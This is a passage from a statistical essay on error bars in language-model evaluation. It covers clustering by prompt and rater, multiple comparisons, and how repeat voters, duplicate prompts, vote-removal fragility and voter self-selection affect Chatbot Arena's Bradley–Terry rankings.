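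### When the prompts are all that matter

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster standard errors depends on how the researchers collected the data, and that correlation within a group is not in itself a reason to cluster. Clustering is necessary if the sample contains only some of the clusters that the conclusion is about, or if whole clusters received the same treatment.

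They demonstrate this with a simulated population divided into 100 groups. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. A random sample of about 100,000 people includes members of every group. The ordinary standard error is about 0.007, and its 95 per cent intervals contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time. The clustered standard error is about 0.05, and its intervals always contain the true effect because they are far too wide. If the 100 groups were instead a sample from 1,000, the clustered standard error would be correct. The data would look the same in both cases, so no statistical test can determine which standard error to use.

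Differences between prompts are a source of error only if the conclusion is meant to apply to other prompts. If a company only wants to know which system does better on a fixed list of 80 requests that its product must handle, those differences are part of what it is measuring. In the example with systems A and B, A's lead was exactly 2, 1 and 0 points on the three passages. If no other passages matter, a correction proposed by Abadie and colleagues reduces the standard error from 0.47 to zero, because the lead did not vary within any passage.

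Most people who read MT-Bench results care about more than its 80 prompts, so clustering by prompt is usually appropriate. But Zheng and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and aimed for challenging ones, so the error bar applies to a hypothetical population of similar prompts. It does not account for how those prompts differ from what people ordinarily ask chatbots.

A fixed list of prompts does not remove the need to cluster standard errors by rater. Clustering is needed even with a fixed panel of raters if each rater judges only one system, because differences in rater severity then don't cancel when the systems are compared. Abadie and colleagues call this clustered assignment.

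Many studies fall between these extremes because they include a large share of the relevant clusters. Survey statisticians then multiply the variance between clusters by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of clusters in the sample and T the number in the population. When Qiu drew tasks from eight of ten eligible repositories, this factor was 0.2.

Qiu also illustrates Abadie and colleagues' argument with a set of maths problems. Grouping the problems by subject and difficulty gave an intraclass correlation of 0.40. The usual intervals contained the true score only 58 per cent of the time when the mix of groups changed from one sample to the next, but 99 per cent of the time when every sample had the same mix.

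### Comparing many systems

A leaderboard with six systems has 15 pairwise comparisons, and each one can produce a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairwise comparisons was significant in 19 per cent of simulations, and in 4 per cent after a Bonferroni correction. In real data from six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 paired differences were significant before correction and three afterwards.

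The paper recommends a mixed-effects model with random intercepts for questions and for clusters of questions. This accounts for difficulty that all systems share, but it has no term for clusters that favour one system. When two systems are compared, the cluster intercept cancels and the model treats the differences between their scores as independent. For systems A and B above, it would miss the increase in the standard error from 0.33 to 0.47. The paper presents Miller's paired and clustered formula as a special case of its model, but the two agree only if no cluster favours one system.

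*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates many of these statistics from a table of scores. One function resamples whole clusters, and another compares all pairs of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. In an analysis of nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

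Chandrahas calls three an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant, because the analysis had only the models' overall scores and a paired test would have more power. That holds if the questions are independent. If questions on the same subject tend to favour the same model, and the subjects are a sample from a wider range, a clustered analysis could find more than three.

The library makes the right analysis easier, but users have to choose it. Its paired permutation test flips the sign of each item's difference separately, like the randomization test that produced too many false positives in Steen and Markert's simulations. It would have the same problem on human ratings from a small panel. Resampling whole prompts would not fix this, because the same few raters would still supply the scores in every resample.

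## Public voting on chatbots: repeat voters and repeated prompts

MT-Bench had 58 raters and 80 prompts. Chatbot Arena, a public website from the same research group, lets anyone write prompts and rate the answers. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena*. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

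Public voting involves so many voters and prompts that dependence should be a much smaller problem than in a study with three raters. Some dependence remains because some people vote many times and some prompts are repeated.

### From votes to scores

Models on the site face different opponents, so their win rates are not directly comparable. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model m a score ξ_m and sets

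P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a model with a lead of 0.32 has a 58 per cent chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-placed model beat the 20th 58 per cent of the time in early 2026, so the top models' scores are close together.

A single score per model can't accurately predict every matchup. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the scores predict. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3 per cent implied by their results against other models.

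Chiang and colleagues anticipated that the model might be wrong, so they used a "sandwich" standard error, which remains valid in large samples even then. Its usual form is

V = H⁻¹ B H⁻¹, with B = Σ_t g_t g_tᵀ

The diagonal of V contains the variances of the scores. H measures how precisely the votes determine the scores. The vector g_t represents the effect of vote t on the scores. Its entry for one model is the result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, and its entry for the other model is the negative of that number. B reflects how far the votes differ from the predictions, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, B and H are about equal and V reduces to the textbook H⁻¹.

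But the sandwich formula, though robust to a wrong model, is not robust to correlated votes, because B adds one term per vote and includes no products of different votes. Suppose a voter sees model A three times, against equally strong opponents, and votes for it every time. Each vote has a pull of 0.5 on A's score, so the three add 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to A's entry in B. Clustering by voter would add the pulls before squaring, which gives 1.5² = 2.25.

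Chiang and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated votes and found that the intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended. But the simulation generated votes from the models' scores alone, without individual differences in voters' tastes, so the test could not detect this problem.

### Does Arena cluster by voter today?

The published intervals appear to treat votes as independent. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards, comes with an example that calculates scores and intervals from three columns, which hold the two models and the winner. The example has no column identifying the voter, so it cannot cluster votes by voter. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which records changes to the method, does not mention such clustering in its entries up to 26 October 2026.

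In July 2025 Arena replaced its bootstrap intervals with a closed-form formula after checking that the two gave nearly the same results. If the bootstrap resampled individual votes, both methods calculated intervals as if the votes were independent, so their agreement is not evidence that the votes are independent.

A newer platform for comparing AI agents, described in *CoArena* (2026), does cluster its intervals by voter, because a single voter casts many votes and that voter's leanings affect all of them.

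### How much do repeat voters matter?

The average Arena user in the January 2024 data contributed 2.7 votes. If everyone voted about that often and two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be at most 1.2. However, Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like. Chiang and colleagues easily found 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each, as well as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times.

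The summary statistics give totals and averages, which don't show how unequal the counts are. The table compares invented distributions with the same number of voters and votes. As in the earlier example of uneven workloads, m is the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of votes.

| Distribution of votes | Design effect with 2 models | Design effect with 50 models |
|---|---|---|
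| Everyone casts about 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| 900 people cast 50 each | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 20 people cast 1,000 each | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 people cast 1,000 each | 42 | 2.6 |

The last column is much lower because a voter's taste for one model mainly affects the votes in which that model appears. With 50 models drawn equally often, each model is in 4 per cent of battles, so someone who casts 1,000 votes judges each one only about 40 times. If a model appears in a share q of battles, m falls to 1 − q + qm. Arena's random assignment of many models therefore considerably reduces the effect of heavy voters.

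This protection is weaker for new models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows the site to show new and leading models more often, and it requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed on the leaderboard. If one voter cast 100 of those 1,000 votes and everyone else cast one each, the design effect for that model would be about 2.

A voter's tastes can also affect their votes on several models. Someone who likes long answers will favour all long-winded models, which increases the true uncertainty when comparing a long-winded model with a terse one.

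Real votes vary more than independent votes would under the Bradley–Terry model. Bakshi and colleagues put the ratio of observed to expected variance at 1.71 in the 2024 data and 1.13 in a smaller release from 2025. If dependence caused all of the excess, the true error bars would be 31 per cent longer than the usual ones for the 2024 data and 6 per cent longer for the 2025 data.

Dependence among votes probably caused only part of the excess. When the statistical model predicts the wrong win rate for a pair, the excess grows in proportion to the number of votes on that pair. The 2024 data had roughly 430 decisive votes per pair and the 2025 data roughly 90, so a wrong model alone would make the excess almost five times as large in 2024, and the actual excess was about 5.5 times as large. Bakshi and colleagues also resampled whole voters when they estimated how one-sided votes between related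 models are. This gave narrower intervals than resampling whole families of models, so voters were not the main source of uncertainty in that estimate.

Even a modest design effect can change the ranks that the leaderboard displays. Arena reports a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. In the example that accompanies Arena-Rank, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. The interval of the second-placed model, an earlier preview version, ends at 1,114, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is alone in first place. A design effect of 1.4 would make the two intervals overlap, although a direct test of the difference would still be significant. Arena's rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap even when the scores differ significantly.

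Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out voters with anomalous patterns, which may remove some of the most frequent voters. If the filter resembles the test that Chiang and colleagues describe, it compares a person's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. In their trial, the stricter version of the test caught 13 of 25 anomalous users and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. Such a test can't easily distinguish careless voters from sincere voters with unusual tastes, and removing the sincere ones makes voters look more alike than they are.

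### When many people send the same prompt

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to models made by Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated 20 per cent of the prompts on average, and 26.5 per cent in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 per cent including near-duplicates.

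Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, worried that companies with access to past prompts could train their models for future ones. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's other claims, including its estimate of how much companies gain by testing many versions privately, but does not address the figures on duplicates. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened its own filter, which now limits the number of votes kept on the most frequent 0.5 per cent of prompts and removes about 10 per cent of all votes.

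Votes can be independent even when prompts repeat. If 1 per cent of chatbot users open with "hi" and each visitor chooses a prompt without regard to the others, about 1 per cent of the votes will concern "hi", but the votes are still independent draws from what people ask. As with a fixed list of prompts, whether to treat the votes as independent depends on which population the conclusion is about.

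Dependence arises when chance determines which prompts become popular. Singh and colleagues mention the question of how many r's there are in "strawberry", a favourite test among the site's users. If such a puzzle spreads online for a month, all the votes on it depend on the same chance event, and a model that happens to solve the puzzle gains from every vote. One person who pastes the same question into many battles also creates dependence, and clustering by voter would account for that.

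Most repeated prompts probably have little effect on the error bars. If duplicates make up 20 per cent of the total, each distinct prompt appears only 1.25 times on average. A few prompts with thousands of votes could have a larger effect, but Arena's filter limits these.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) offers a rough parallel from a benchmark in which language models propose research ideas. Its 1,200 comparisons are grouped into 200 sets of six, and the comparisons within each set share the same background literature and the same four proposals. Resampling whole sets widened the Bradley–Terry intervals by 11 to 27 per cent, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.05 to 0.12. The order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

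The dispute with LMArena also provided a small check on Arena's error bars, because Singh and colleagues had submitted identical copies of a model under different names. In the example LMArena cites, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,054, with margins of error of about 27 and 20 points. The 15-point difference is less than one standard error, so it is consistent with the intervals. But a single pair can't show whether intervals are a third too short, and a heavy voter who judged both copies would have shifted both scores in the same direction.

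### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A different kind of fragility has attracted more attention: removing a few votes can change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes that would do this. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote influences the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the search may miss a smaller set.

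| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. GPT-4-1106-preview had unexpectedly lost those votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

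Standard errors measure random variation, but Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the votes that most affected the ranking, so their result doesn't show that Arena's standard errors are too small. If two models are practically tied, removing a couple of well-chosen votes will reverse their order even if every vote is independent and every error bar is correct. The error bars would already show that the votes can't settle which model is better. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings based on confidence intervals could be sensitive, since removing a small share of the votes could leave a sole leader sharing first place. That can happen whenever two intervals only just fail to overlap.

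Conversely, if one person casts 1,000 votes for the same model, removing a handful of votes may change nothing, even though the model's lead depends on that person's taste. Removing all of a voter's votes, as in the emoji study, would be a better check for dependence.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed prompts, but its smaller size also matters. If two models are compared using n votes, a lead that is just significant at the 5 per cent level disappears after removing about 1.96/√n of the votes. That is 3.4 per cent of 3,355 votes but only 0.8 per cent of 57,477. Equally strong evidence therefore looks more fragile in a larger dataset when robustness is measured as a percentage of votes. MT-Bench also had only six models, with a clearer gap at the top.

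Careless voting is a separate problem. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) replaced 10 per cent of the votes with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places in the ranking.

### Rankings for individual voters

Several papers from 2026 question whether one ranking can serve everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) criticizes the Bradley–Terry model for treating all votes as if they came from one average person, and aims for leaderboards that fairly represent groups with different preferences. With such a leaderboard, a user who tries the top three models should have a good chance of finding one they like.

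*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranks the models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. Only 9.6 per cent of the personal Bradley–Terry rankings had a statistically significant correlation with the overall ranking. The figure was 42.6 per cent for rankings based on Elo scores, which are updated after every vote. The paper concludes that the overall ranking is a poor guide to most users' preferences.

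The evidence for that conclusion is weak. One person's votes are few compared with the number of models, so a personal ranking is noisy. Someone whose tastes matched the overall ranking exactly could still fail to show a significant correlation. The two scoring methods also gave very different results for the same people's votes, which suggests that much of the finding comes from the method.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that Arena users cast fewer than three votes each on average, and that one user's votes may reveal nothing about another's preferences. Three votes are too few to determine one person's preferences, but better error bars require much less information than personal rankings do. A few votes from each of tens of thousands of people can show how much preferences vary overall. A Bradley–Terry model with random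 effects for voters, like the one Girard and colleagues used for synthetic speech, could use that variation.

### Who chooses to vote

Even independent votes can give a wrong ranking if the voters don't represent the people the ranking is meant for. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that people select themselves twice, first by using the site and then by deciding to vote.

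Suppose model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes by enthusiasts but only 45 per cent of votes by everyone else. If enthusiasts cast 80 per cent of the votes, A wins 57 per cent of the total. But if enthusiasts make up only 10 per cent of chatbot users, the figure for all users is 46.5 per cent, and B is the more popular model. With 10,000 independent votes, the standard error is half a percentage point, while the bias is 10.5 points. A million votes would shrink the standard error to 0.05 points and leave the bias unchanged. Accounting for clustering can widen the interval around 57 per cent, but it doesn't remove the bias.

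The mix of voters also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024, so models tested in different periods received different prompts and were probably judged by different people.

According to its policy, Arena keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model by giving less weight to battles between frequently shown models. This weighting does not correct for who votes, which would require information about the voters. HUMAINE, a separate leaderboard, records each rater's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). Analysts can use such records to reweight votes to match a chosen population, but only on the recorded characteristics. If enthusiasts differ from other people of the same age and background,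 reweighting by age and background will not remove the resulting bias.
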